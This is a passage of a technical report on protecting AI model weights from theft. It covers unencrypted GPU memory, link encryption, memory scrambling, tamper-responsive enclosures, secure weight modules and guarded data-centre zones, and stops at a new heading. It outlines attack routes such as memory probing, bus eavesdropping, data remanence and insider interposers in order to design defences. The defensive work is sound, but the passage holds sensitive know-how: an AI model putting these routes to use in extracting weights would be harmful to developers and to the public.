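In confidential mode, the H100 sets aside a protected region of HBM, and firewalls on PCIe and NVLink stop other devices from reading it. Programs can move data in or out of this region only through the GPU's copy engines, whose hardware encrypts any data that leaves. Inside the region, the cores work on plaintext at full speed. NVIDIA does not encrypt the H100's HBM because its engineers consider memory inside the package secure against common physical attack tools such as interposers.

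These controls close some routes to the weights. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA normally allows other companies' devices to read HBM directly, and that confidential computing blocks this. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, adds that the baseboard management controller can see only general information about the card's health, and that the GPU disables a connection engineers use for debugging. A technician who can log in to the management controller therefore can't use it to read the weights. But a firewall only deals with requests that reach the GPU, so it can't stop someone from probing the wires between the memory and the processor.

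The evidence for Blackwell is less direct. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that weights are in plaintext in HBM on both Hopper and Blackwell, even in confidential mode. NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), doesn't state this outright. It mentions keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", but Nertney used almost the same phrase in 2023 for the H100, whose HBM is not encrypted. NVIDIA also calls its GPU workloads "memory-encrypted" elsewhere, which could be misread as a statement that Blackwell encrypts its HBM.

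StorageReview reports that the Rubin system encrypts data in transit on every bus, but this doesn't settle whether data stored in HBM is encrypted. Unless NVIDIA states otherwise for a particular GPU, a developer should assume that its HBM holds readable weights.

It is hard to say how much protection the package gives. The cheap interposer attacks on CPU memory relied on a socket, which HBM doesn't have. An attacker would have to open the package and reach very fine wiring without stopping the processor. Jain and colleagues say that hardware probing could recover weights from HBM, but they didn't attempt it, so the cost remains unknown. A technician with a few minutes at the rack almost certainly couldn't do it. A customer that hosts the model and has spare GPUs to practise on would have a much better chance.

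Nertney and Mandakolathur make a similar distinction in NVIDIA's threat model. They include "basic physical attacks", such as interposers on PCIe and on the CPU's memory, and exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". NVIDIA therefore promises slightly more than Thiergart and colleagues suggest when they say that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. But its protection of CPU memory depends on Intel and AMD, and TEE.fail undermined that protection two months after the white paper's August 2025 update.

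### Decrypting weights on the way to the cores

A designer could move the boundary back to the processor by keeping the weights encrypted in external memory and decrypting them only as they enter the chip. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes this for edge devices, the small computers that run AI models in places such as cars and medical equipment. The AI accelerator in these devices usually shares ordinary memory with the CPU. Naskar demonstrated the danger on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, where someone with normal administrator rights could recover all the weights of three small models without exploiting any flaw.

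Tessera puts a decryption circuit between this shared memory and the accelerator. When the accelerator requests a 64-byte block of weights, the circuit generates a keystream, a string of random-looking bits, from the block's address and a secret key. It then combines the keystream with the ciphertext to recover the weights and writes them to memory on the chip. The CPU can't read that memory, and the plaintext never goes back to the shared memory. Best's chip handled instructions in much the same way.

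The keystream depends on the address and the key but not on the data, so the circuit can generate it during the memory read. On three processors, Naskar measured 4 to 17 nanoseconds to generate a keystream and 39 to 72 to read memory, so the keystream would normally be ready before the ciphertext arrived. Naskar projects that Tessera would keep 98.4 percent of the unprotected bandwidth. On the Xavier, a circuit that started work only after the ciphertext arrived would keep 72 percent.

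Block size also matters. Some encryption systems work on pages of 4,096 bytes, so an accelerator that needs only 128 bytes has to fetch 32 times as much data as it uses. Small models often read data in 128-byte pieces. A large language model reads its weights in much longer runs, so large blocks would add less overhead.

Frozen weights suit this method well. Reusing a keystream to encrypt different data is unsafe because comparing the ciphertexts reveals how the plaintexts differ. Frozen weights avoid this problem because each address always holds the same data, provided each model has its own starting value. Encrypting the KV cache would require a counter or some other way to get a fresh keystream for each write.

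Nobody has manufactured Tessera. Naskar measured the delays on existing processors and calculated the rest. The design also has no integrity check, so an attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of a weight. Naskar calls this the highest-priority gap and worries mainly that it could make the model give wrong answers. It could also threaten secrecy, given that Kuhn defeated the DS5002FP partly because that chip accepted altered data. Naskar suggests an authentication code for each block and a hash tree over the codes. Frozen weights may not need the tree if each code also covers the block's address.

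### What encrypting HBM would cost

Jain and colleagues say, without having measured it, that encrypting HBM would impose "prohibitive overhead" because the cores read the weights every time the model produces a token. Naskar's estimates allow a rough check. A Tessera circuit that handles 22.4 gigabytes a second would take up about 0.04 square millimetres of silicon and use 90 milliwatts on an older 28-nanometre manufacturing process.

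| | Bandwidth to decrypt | Silicon area | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessera's circuit, as estimated by Naskar | 22.4 GB/s | 0.04 mm² | 0.09 W |
| Scaled up to the H100's HBM | 3 TB/s | 5 mm² | 12 W |
| Scaled up to Rubin's HBM | 22 TB/s | 39 mm² | 88 W |

An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 12 watts would add less than 2 percent. The last two rows multiply Naskar's estimate and leave out the difficulty of fitting hundreds of these circuits around a processor that is already hard to cool, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

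The main overhead of an integrity check would be memory. If each 64-byte block had an 8-byte authentication code, the codes would take up a ninth of the memory and bandwidth, which on a Rubin GPU is 32 gigabytes and 2.4 terabytes a second. Using one code for every 512 bytes would reduce both shares to about 1.5 percent. The GPU would then have to read all 512 bytes to check any of them, but it usually needs the neighbouring weights anyway.

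NVIDIA's encrypted links are better evidence that the overhead of encrypting memory is manageable. Rubin's NVLink carries up to 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU, more than an H100's total HBM bandwidth, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the same performance with this traffic encrypted as without. Encrypting Rubin's HBM would take about six times as much encryption capacity as encrypting its NVLink traffic. That is a serious engineering burden, but "prohibitive" seems too strong. A better explanation for the H100's unencrypted memory is the one NVIDIA gives, that attackers can't easily reach inside the package.

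### Erasing the key leaves readable weights behind

A bank's HSM can protect everything it has encrypted by erasing one short key. In a GPU server, this method protects the weights on disk and in a confidential virtual machine's memory, which the CPU encrypts. It doesn't protect the weights in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because the GPU has already decrypted them and they remain there in plaintext after the key is erased. A tamper response would also have to overwrite HBM or cut its power.

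NVIDIA already treats erasing keys and clearing memory as separate jobs. According to Nertney, the H100 loses its session keys when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. When an administrator switches confidential mode on or off, the required reset also locks the GPU's memory until firmware has cleared it, along with the registers and on-chip memories. This lock is meant to prevent cold boot attacks, but the clearing starts with a reset, which opening the case of a running server doesn't necessarily cause.

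If a GPU could overwrite all of its HBM at full bandwidth, an H100 would need about 27 milliseconds and a Rubin GPU about 13. GPUs can do this in parallel, so a larger model spread across more of them wouldn't take longer. But an HSM can detect an attack in about a millisecond, and a tool moving at a metre per second would travel 13 to 27 millimetres before the GPU finished erasing. The GPU would also need power and a working memory controller throughout, whereas an HSM's erasing circuit is simple and independent of the main processor.

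Cutting the power is simpler, but data can remain in memory for a time afterward, which is called data remanence. Halderman and colleagues measured how long it lasted in plug-in modules, so their results may not apply to HBM. They could also move a cold module to another computer, but a stack of HBM inside a GPU package is hard to move. An attacker would more likely have to restart the same GPU and get past its memory lock.

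Erasure would be much easier if HBM held only ciphertext, because the device could erase the key and then clear its on-chip memory. Naskar calculates that an edge accelerator could clear its two to four megabytes of on-chip memory in 5 to 10 microseconds, including the time to save its state. A data-centre GPU has more on-chip memory, but also more bandwidth to clear it.

The difference grows with the number of machines. NVIDIA lists 12 petabytes of HBM for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. To make such a site respond to tampering, an operator would need a reliable way to clear each GPU's memory and could not rely on a central key service to do it.

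### What crosses the links

Weights cross PCIe, or an equivalent link, when the server loads a model. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Hermes, in which someone rebuilt a neural network exactly just by listening to PCIe traffic, with no access to the server's software. They reproduced this result for a small classifier, but they simulated the traffic because they had no hardware for tapping the bus.

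The intermediate results that GPUs exchange during inference contain information about the customer's text, and a large enough record of them could also reveal something about the weights. Encrypting the weights only during loading would therefore leave part of premise 3 unmet.

Links are easier to protect than memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA's encryption uses a different starting value for each message, so sending the same data twice produces different ciphertext. An authentication tag reveals any change to the message. The sender and receiver each count the messages, and the receiver rejects a replayed message because it no longer matches the current count. One counter at each end is enough to guarantee freshness because messages arrive once and in order. Memory has to return any block at any time, so it needs a hash tree or something similar. NVIDIA's encrypted links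 therefore provide secrecy, integrity and freshness together, which current server memory does not.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, found that the CPU and GPU encrypt the contents of certain commands but not the records that keep track of them. An observer may therefore learn something about what the GPU is doing, but not be able to read the weights.

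### From one encrypted GPU to a rack

The GPU can't read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly. On Hopper, the virtual machine puts encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it. NVIDIA initially measured a speed of about 4 gigabytes a second, limited by how fast the CPU could encrypt. At that speed, filling an H100's memory takes 20 seconds instead of just over one. The delay hardly matters for frozen weights, because they are transferred only once each time the model loads. With a compatible CPU, Blackwell can encrypt data in the link hardware and avoid the extra copying.

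Traffic between GPUs is harder to protect because it continues while the model is answering, so any delay slows every reply. According to NVIDIA's documentation, encrypting this traffic on Hopper meant passing it all through the GPU's copy engines, which slowed some workloads. NVIDIA therefore introduced Protected PCIe, a mode in which eight GPUs serve one virtual machine and the NVLink connections between them are treated as trusted and left unencrypted. In its announcement, NVIDIA describes removing NVLink encryption as a way to improve performance.

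| Generation and mode | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU over NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one GPU | Encrypted | Not used |
| Hopper, eight GPUs in Protected PCIe mode | Encrypted | Plaintext |
| Blackwell, up to eight GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted |

In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could expose data on Hopper's NVLink. The reply was yes, and it called Protected PCIe mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security", but it also described practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can interpret its signals is hard to obtain. The attacker would also probably have to modify the circuit board, which might slow the system or corrupt data in a way the user would notice. These obstacles should stop an ordinary technician,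 but they offer much less protection against a state that can build its own equipment or a customer with spare machines.

Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but the software to use them came later. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and was told that a later release would add it. A subsequent post confirmed that encrypted eight-GPU systems worked with NVIDIA's 590 driver. A developer should check the driver and the mode as well as the GPU model.

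The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends encryption to a full rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. Its 72 GPUs have almost 21 terabytes of HBM in total, so even a model of several terabytes can run without sending anything over an unencrypted link. A technician who replaces a cable or a switch in the rack should see only ciphertext, which fixes the most obvious weakness of Hopper's eight-GPU mode.

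Jain and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's protection doesn't cover the InfiniBand or Ethernet connections between racks, and that a single machine without confidential computing can break the protection of a whole system. The operator has to encrypt traffic between racks by other means. For connections between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues ask for two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

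Rack-scale encryption also doesn't change how data is handled inside each package. If Rubin's HBM holds plaintext, an attacker could look for part of the model in 72 places in the rack, each outside the processor's own silicon. Each would hold only a fraction of a large model, but four GPUs can hold a trillion-parameter model, and RAND warned that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities.

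### Scrambling the weights in memory

If the chipmaker didn't build encryption into HBM, a developer can't add it, but can make the memory's contents harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues' CloakLM does this in software. AI software normally stores each layer of a model in one continuous stretch of memory, with the layers in order. Someone who copies the memory can use this layout to work out which weights belong together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them across memory in two-megabyte pages. It also fills spare PCIe capacity with meaningless traffic to slow anyone copying data over that link.

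The team tested CloakLM with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on NVIDIA's L40S. They describe this GPU's memory as HBM, but it is GDDR6, which sits in separate chips on the circuit board. The scattering should work the same way on either type. For two of the models, the share of memory stored in continuous stretches fell from over 90 percent to below 3 percent.

They then tried to rebuild models from copies of the memory. In about eight hours, they could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of a model without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes with it. In the simulated PCIe attack, CloakLM reduced the stolen classifier's accuracy from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance. Scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and repeating it every 1,500 steps didn't measurably slow the model. The extra PCIe traffic slowed loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte.

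This protection is useful and costs very little, but it leaves the weights in plaintext. Sixty-four megabytes make 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 10³⁵ ways. That is too many to try, but a thief with a better method might not need to try whole arrangements. After copying the memory, they could spend years putting the pages in order, rather than eight hours. Slowing the theft of 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to eight minutes also matters little if the thief is alone with the server overnight.

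Jain and colleagues say they aim to raise the cost of theft and can't guarantee secrecy. They would count CloakLM as a success if rebuilding a stolen model cost more than training an equivalent one, which an eight-hour test can't establish. CloakLM also trusts the host's operating system and hypervisor, because anyone who can read the record of where each page went can reassemble the model. On its own, it may hinder a technician with a probe but not a cloud administrator. Confidential computing is designed to keep the administrator out, so using both gives better protection.

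### Chips without external memory

Some accelerators don't use HBM. Groq's first chip had 230 megabytes of on-chip memory and no external memory, so a terabyte of weights would need more than 4,300 chips. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, so the same weights would need 23 of these processors. The approach is no longer niche. Tom's Hardware lists the newer Groq 3 alongside the Rubin GPU as one of the main computing chips in NVIDIA's latest systems.

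If a model runs entirely from on-chip memory, there are no wires between the processor and separate memory chips for an attacker to probe. The boundary can be the edge of the chip, as it was in Best's design. This approach requires many more chips, and so many more links between them, which must be encrypted fast enough not to slow the model down. The device also has to clear the on-chip memory after tampering, since it holds plaintext weights, but it can do this faster than a GPU can clear HBM.

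The start-up Taalas goes further and builds a model's weights permanently into the chip's circuitry. After manufacture, the weights never cross a bus to reach the chip, nobody has to deliver a key, and an attacker can't load a different model to study how the hardware processes it. This may be the hardest target for someone trying to eavesdrop on the wiring of a running server.

A chip with built-in weights may be among the easiest targets for someone who can take the hardware away. It always contains the model, whereas a GPU in a warehouse is normally empty. Repair and delivery workers would be handling the weights, and anyone who stole a chip could run the model at once by plugging it in. To copy the weights into another system, thieves would have to examine the circuits under a microscope. This is difficult, but they could take as long as they liked, and they could practise on several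 chips because every copy contains the same weights.

The manufacturer is another weak point because it needs the weights, or a circuit design from which someone could derive them, before it can make the chip. This creates a readable copy outside any sealed device and makes the factory's staff insiders. The usual response to tampering doesn't work either, because the chip has no key to erase that would make the weights unreadable, and the weights remain when the power is cut. The owner could erase the model only by physically destroying the chip.

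## Putting accelerators inside tamper-responsive enclosures

Most large models run on GPUs that hold readable weights in HBM, outside the processor's own silicon. A designer can still bring the weights inside the security boundary by enlarging it to include the memory, the wiring and, if necessary, a whole rack or building. Premise 4 then applies to everything inside, so the enclosure has to detect any attempt to open it and erase the weights before anyone can read them.

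Much of the public analysis of such enclosures comes from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), a proposed way for companies and countries to prove how they use their AI chips, for example to show that they are complying with a treaty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an accelerator sealed together with all its memory and a "guarantee processor", a small chip that monitors what enters and leaves and encrypts the outgoing data. The paper lists protecting weights among the uses, because a sealed device could encrypt a model so that only another approved device could decrypt it. A companion report by Petrie and Aarne compares the engineering options.

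### How large to make the enclosure

The enclosure could surround a chip, its circuit board, a tray (a flat server that slides into a rack), a rack or an entire data centre. The first four rows of this table follow Petrie and Aarne, and the last reflects the facilities proposed by RAND and by Thiergart and colleagues.

| Boundary | Security | Repair | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | Tampering needs advanced tools, and each break exposes one accelerator | Staff replace the whole accelerator | Longest, because the chipmaker has to build it in |
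| Circuit board | Each break exposes one accelerator, but there is more wall to attack | Staff replace the whole board | Shorter if another company can add it afterwards |
| Tray | One break exposes several accelerators | Staff replace the tray or leave failed parts inside | Shorter still if it fits a standard tray |
| Rack | One break exposes dozens of accelerators | The rack needs spare accelerators inside | Similar to a tray if it fits a standard rack |
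| Building | Everyone admitted is already inside | Staff repair machines normally, under supervision | Construction time, but no new kind of accelerator |

A small enclosure has to fit one accelerator's exact shape and cooling, while a larger one only has to fit dimensions that manufacturers already share, such as the MGX standard that NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks use. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that building flexHEG hardware into all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development. A treaty has to allow for that delay because a country could keep using its old chips in the meantime. An AI company that only wants to protect its own weights can avoid the delay by loading them only onto the new hardware.

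With smaller enclosures, a thief also has to open more of them. To steal a whole trillion-parameter model, a thief would have to defeat four or more enclosures if each GPU had its own, but only one if the whole rack shared an enclosure.

On the other hand, a large enclosure allows more time for erasure. A tool could advance 13 to 27 millimetres before a GPU had overwritten all its HBM. A rack can easily fit a larger gap than that between its walls and the nearest memory, but a chip package cannot. A designer can get both advantages by putting small enclosures inside a large one. Petrie and Aarne favour this for chip-sized enclosures, because an outer wall makes it harder to get delicate tools into position.

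Data that cross the boundary need encryption, and a wider boundary leaves less to encrypt. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its HBM would take work equal to about 11 percent of the chip's computing power, compared with 3 percent for NVLink and 0.5 percent for PCIe. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits should be more efficient. The HBM overhead is still a reason a designer might put the boundary around the package, which keeps that traffic inside, rather than around the processor alone.

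The Vera Rubin NVL72 already encrypts every link in the rack, so a designer could seal each tray separately and leave the cables and switches outside, where technicians can reach them.

### Heat, coolant and cables

Trapped heat limited the speed of even the IBM 4758, and modern accelerators produce far more of it. NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU, gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the GPUs alone in a rack of 72 can produce about 86 kilowatts.

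One option is to run the protective mesh between the chip and the metal plate that cools it. Petrie and Aarne note that this layer would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Plastic typically conducts about 0.3 watts per metre per degree. If 1,200 watts flow through 16 square centimetres of chip and the mesh sits in a plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick, one side of the film would have to be 250 °C hotter than the other. With a security chip that gives off five watts, the difference would be about one degree. An HSM's plastic mesh and resin therefore can't simply go over the face of a GPU.

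The designer can instead put the cooling plate inside the enclosure, but the heat then has to get out through the wall. Air cooling requires holes in the wall, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with a metal-coated foam that has no straight path through it, and using radio signals to detect any change in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, which racks like the NVL72 need anyway, pipes can pass through a similar barrier, or coolant can circulate in a closed loop inside and pass its heat to a second loop outside through a heat exchanger in the wall.

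The closed loop seems safest because it leaves no pipe through which someone could insert a probe. But a technician can't repair a leak or a failed pump in the sealed inner loop without opening the enclosure.

Power and data cables also have to cross the enclosure wall. Encryption protects the data cables, but a processor's power consumption varies with what it is computing, so someone who measures the power drawn through the cable may learn something about the data. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues require dedicated equipment to smooth the power supply, though they place it at the edge of the facility rather than at each accelerator.

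### Failed parts

When a bank's HSM fails, the bank replaces it. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails every day. Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody can reopen once sealed. The more accelerators an enclosure contains, the sooner one is likely to fail. This table gives the chance of at least one failure within a year, for two assumed failure rates.

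| Accelerators in the enclosure | If 1 percent fail each year | If 5 percent fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 8 | 8% | 34% |
| 72 | 52% | 98% |

Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, much as solid-state drives include spare memory. At a failure rate of 5 percent a year, a sealed rack would need to start with about 93 accelerators, or 29 percent more, to have 72 still working after five years. At 1 percent, it would need about 76, or 6 percent more. They guess that buyers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent in typical circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation and 20 percent if senior leaders strongly supported the project. Whether a sealed rack is affordable therefore depends heavily on the failure rate, which is mostly known only to operators.

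The spares also have to be easy to bring into use. In an NVL72, every GPU connects to central switches, so the system can route around a failed one. Google's TPU accelerators connect to their neighbours in a grid, so a single failure disrupts the routes between the others.

A sealed tray that staff can remove whole is probably the best compromise for repairs. The technician replaces the tray and sends it back to the manufacturer still sealed. One failed accelerator therefore takes several working ones out of service, but the technician never needs to open anything that has held weights.

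### False alarms

Petrie and Aarne list a low false-alarm rate as a design goal but set no target. If each enclosure averaged one false alarm every hundred years, a site with 40,000 separately enclosed GPUs would have 400 a year. With rack-sized enclosures, the same site would have five or six a year, each affecting 72 GPUs.

Both cases affect the same total number of GPUs, but the amount of disruption differs. A model spread across a rack may stop working when it loses one GPU, so 400 single-GPU alarms could cause 400 interruptions. This favours larger enclosures, although an enclosure around a rack has more wall area and more sensors than one around a chip, so it would probably have more false alarms.

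The owner can reload frozen weights after each interruption, but staff still have to investigate the alarm. If there is one a day, they might start treating alarms as routine, and an attacker could then hide a real attempt among them.

### Erasing secrets or disabling the chip

Someone who breaks into an accelerator may want the weights inside it, or may want to use the accelerator without any restrictions that its guarantee processor enforces. Erasing all secrets protects the weights, but the GPU can still compute afterward, so a country could use it to train a model in breach of a treaty.

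For that second purpose, Petrie and Aarne say the enclosure should permanently disable the accelerator before anyone can bypass the restrictions. For example, a chipmaker could build in thousands of tiny connections that a high voltage permanently changes, so the chip stops working. These connections have to be part of the original chip design, but Petrie and Aarne also describe cruder electrical methods that other companies could add later. Petrie and colleagues make disabling optional, and they keep the tamper-response system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the tamper response remotely.

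A company that only wants to protect weights has little reason to disable the device. It needs the device to erase the weights and the identity key, and without that key the device can't pass as genuine later. Disabling also makes false alarms much more expensive. In the example of 40,000 separately enclosed GPUs, each false alarm would destroy a GPU instead of interrupting it, and the operator would lose 1 percent of its GPUs every year.

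### The secure weight module

The enclosures described so far surround an ordinary accelerator, which can run almost any program, including one that copies weights. Gekker and colleagues would redesign the accelerator as well. Their secure weight module (SWM) would perform only the operations that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, needs for inference. Fixed pathways would let it use the write-once weight store without letting weights out, and a minimal interface would accept only a few commands. The SWM would also have these protections:

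- **Internal checks.** The hardware limits when each part can use the internal bus, and checks memory addresses and the order of operations. These checks should stop weights leaking through timing or invalid commands.
- **An integrity monitor.** An independent circuit continuously confirms that the processor is performing only valid operations, and raises a fault if it isn't.
- **A hardened enclosure.** It detects intrusion and erases its secrets, and also resists attempts to learn them from power consumption or electromagnetic signals.

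Gekker and colleagues claim that the SWM would give an attacker far fewer components to exploit than a TEE, and that it might be simple enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has a particular property. They consider formal verification impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors. The fixed pathways could also prevent the composition attacks that Thiergart and colleagues describe, in which a hostile host combines permitted operations to copy the weights out. These advantages are all predictions, since nobody has built an SWM.

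Capacity is an unsolved problem because the proposed design stores the weights on the chip, and current GPUs have only enough on-chip memory for a tiny fraction of a large model. A practical SWM would have to enclose HBM as well or split the model across many modules connected by encrypted links. Enclosing HBM would raise the same heat, repair and erasure problems as enclosing an ordinary GPU.

Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10 percent, and expect the restricted processor to slow the module down more than the security features do. They accept that an SWM may not work with all existing AI software, because it is meant for the most sensitive deployments. Maintenance would also be awkward, because a firmware update changes the measurements that a device reports during attestation. Owners therefore need a way to install updates without making genuine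 devices look suspicious. Engineers would also have to diagnose faults from signed error reports that reveal nothing about the weights.

Ratings by 14 workshop participants placed the SWM eighth for importance. The experts apparently considered it valuable but hard, since it missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that also counted the effort required and how much work others were already doing.

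Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against state attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop. Their source is a five-page chapter in a 2023 book on data protection and encryption. The chapter predates 1,200-watt GPUs, so the estimate may be too optimistic for an enclosure around one. The estimate also covers only the tamper resistance, while the complete module needs a new processor as well.

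Some of the paper's authors have commercial interests in AI security. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security testing and auditing to AI companies. Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded it and own shares. Everett Smith co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. In their disclosure, they connect these interests to the paper's recommendations on testing, auditing, standards and agents, and don't mention the SWM. However, Irregular's researchers helped design the ranking process. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias. Lahav and another author, RAND's Sella Nevo, also worked on RAND's 2024 report, which proposed a similar device, so the two proposals shouldn't count as independent support for the idea.

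### Prototypes and tests

Very little public testing exists. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power consumption, which tests the monitoring but not the enclosure. They also cite a prototype that uses radio signals to detect intrusion. Its developers had tried it only against metal probes, so it is unclear whether it would detect plastic or glass ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for using network traffic to verify what a data centre computes, cites a project called TamperSec that aims to secure AI hardware against physical tampering, but gives no test results for it.

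One public experiment did involve a data-centre GPU. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, argued that physically destroying a GPU gives stronger protection than erasing its secrets. Of eight tests on NVIDIA's P100, a GPU from 2016, four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The talk concluded that the method is reliable when set up correctly, but eight tests of several arrangements can't show how often it would fail.

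The team also triggered the destruction itself, so the tests don't show whether a sensor would have detected an attacker in time. A product would need permits, approval for shipping, trained handlers and a casing that protected people nearby even during deliberate tampering. One advantage of destruction over erasure is that an attacker can't restart a shattered GPU to look for data lingering in its HBM. But a false alarm could trigger the destruction while a technician was standing next to the machine, which is a strong argument against using this method in an ordinary data centre.

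None of this is a public test of a sealed accelerator running a model while someone tries to break in. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a publicly funded research programme to develop such hardware, either modelled on the programmes of the US defence research agency DARPA or run by a dedicated research organisation.

### The building as the boundary

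An AI company using ordinary GPUs can already put its security boundary around a room or building. Thiergart and colleagues base their draft rules for SL5 on ICD 705, the US government's standard for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. They call the protected area a Red Zone. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with radio shielding, and it has no windows unless safety rules require them. The draft rules forbid wireless devices, cameras and microphones inside.

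Everyone enters through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that admits one authorized person at a time. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. An escort must stay with anyone else, including a technician from the manufacturer, and log everything that person does.

The systems that can read the most sensitive weights also sit in shielded racks, which reduce electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, so that nobody outside can use those signals to learn about the data. Thiergart and colleagues also cap how fast data can leave over the network, which works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. Staff have to use encrypted physical media to move anything that exceeds the cap.

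Red Zones have motion sensors and intrusion alarms but rely on guards to respond. The guards must arrive within five minutes if protected material is accessible in the open, or within 15 if it is in approved containers. An HSM can react in about a millisecond. The guards' slower response is acceptable against a burglar who still has several barriers to get through, but it doesn't help against an authorized technician, who sets off no alarm.

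The two-person rule is meant to guard against that technician, but some attacks look like ordinary work. An insider could install a memory interposer while appearing to replace a faulty memory module, so the second person would have to recognize the wrong part. Thiergart and colleagues also require staff to inspect critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, using methods that include X-ray examination.

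In August 2026, RAND proposed a more specialized building, the secure inference data center (SIDC). It would only run finished models, so it could leave out most of what a normal data center needs. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would formally verify the protocols between the parts. RAND recommends SIDCs for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that their fixed software and limited connections make them unsuitable for many other uses.

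Slides by Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026), titled *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe how to secure an AI data centre against a state, and give an idea of what operating a building like this could involve. Comer and Young concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential. They chose a custom facility with fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and as few people on site as possible. Users would have to accept delays and intermittent service. Tolerating delays should also help with insiders, because a failed machine can wait until a properly supervised technician is available.

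RAND claims that companies can build SIDCs today, but in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. These positions are compatible because an SIDC does much less than the research and training systems RAND had in mind then. RAND also recommends that companies begin detailed design and prototyping, so its claim means that the components exist, even though nobody has yet shown that the finished facility works.

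### Choosing between them

The choice depends mainly on who controls the building. A developer that runs its own data centre can hire the guards and choose the technicians, so it can use a protected building as a good defence against a lone insider without waiting for new hardware. It can also repair machines normally, and a false alarm brings guards without erasing anything. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes this approach to a related problem, requiring guarded premises and inspection rather than relying on seals or PUFs alone to defend against tampering.

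If a hostile customer or cloud operator owns the building, the building's security can't protect the developer's model weights. Only an enclosure around the hardware itself can help, which is the best reason to use enclosures despite their cost and the lack of testing.

There is no convincing evidence that either approach would stop a state. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the best current enclosures would, and say that hardware security favours the attacker more than cryptography does. They mention rumours of more advanced defences in US government projects, which outsiders can't assess. Gekker and colleagues note that FIPS 140-3 wasn't explicitly designed for such adversaries, so even a Level 4 certificate wouldn't prove that an enclosure could resist them. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

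Protecting weights also demands more from an enclosure than enforcing a treaty does. A country that wants to break a limit on training has to defeat thousands of enclosures, so making each attack expensive may be enough to deter it. A weight thief has to defeat only enough enclosures to obtain one copy of the model. If that copy is spread across four enclosures and the thief has an even chance of opening each one undetected, the thief would succeed with all four only one time in 16, and a single failure could alert the owner. But a state could buy identical devices and practise until it rarely failed, so the defender's odds could be much worse.

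A secure building depends on people in a way that an enclosure doesn't. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough for SL5 without government help. Under their draft, a company's own security officer certifies its facilities, and they ask whether this gives any meaningful assurance. A spy who altered a chip at the factory could bypass both the building and the enclosure.

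The draft therefore requires tamper protection on the accelerators inside a Red Zone, in addition to the guards and walls. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but they list as an open question whether accelerators that meet their requirements will be available in time.

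## Insiders who need not open the device

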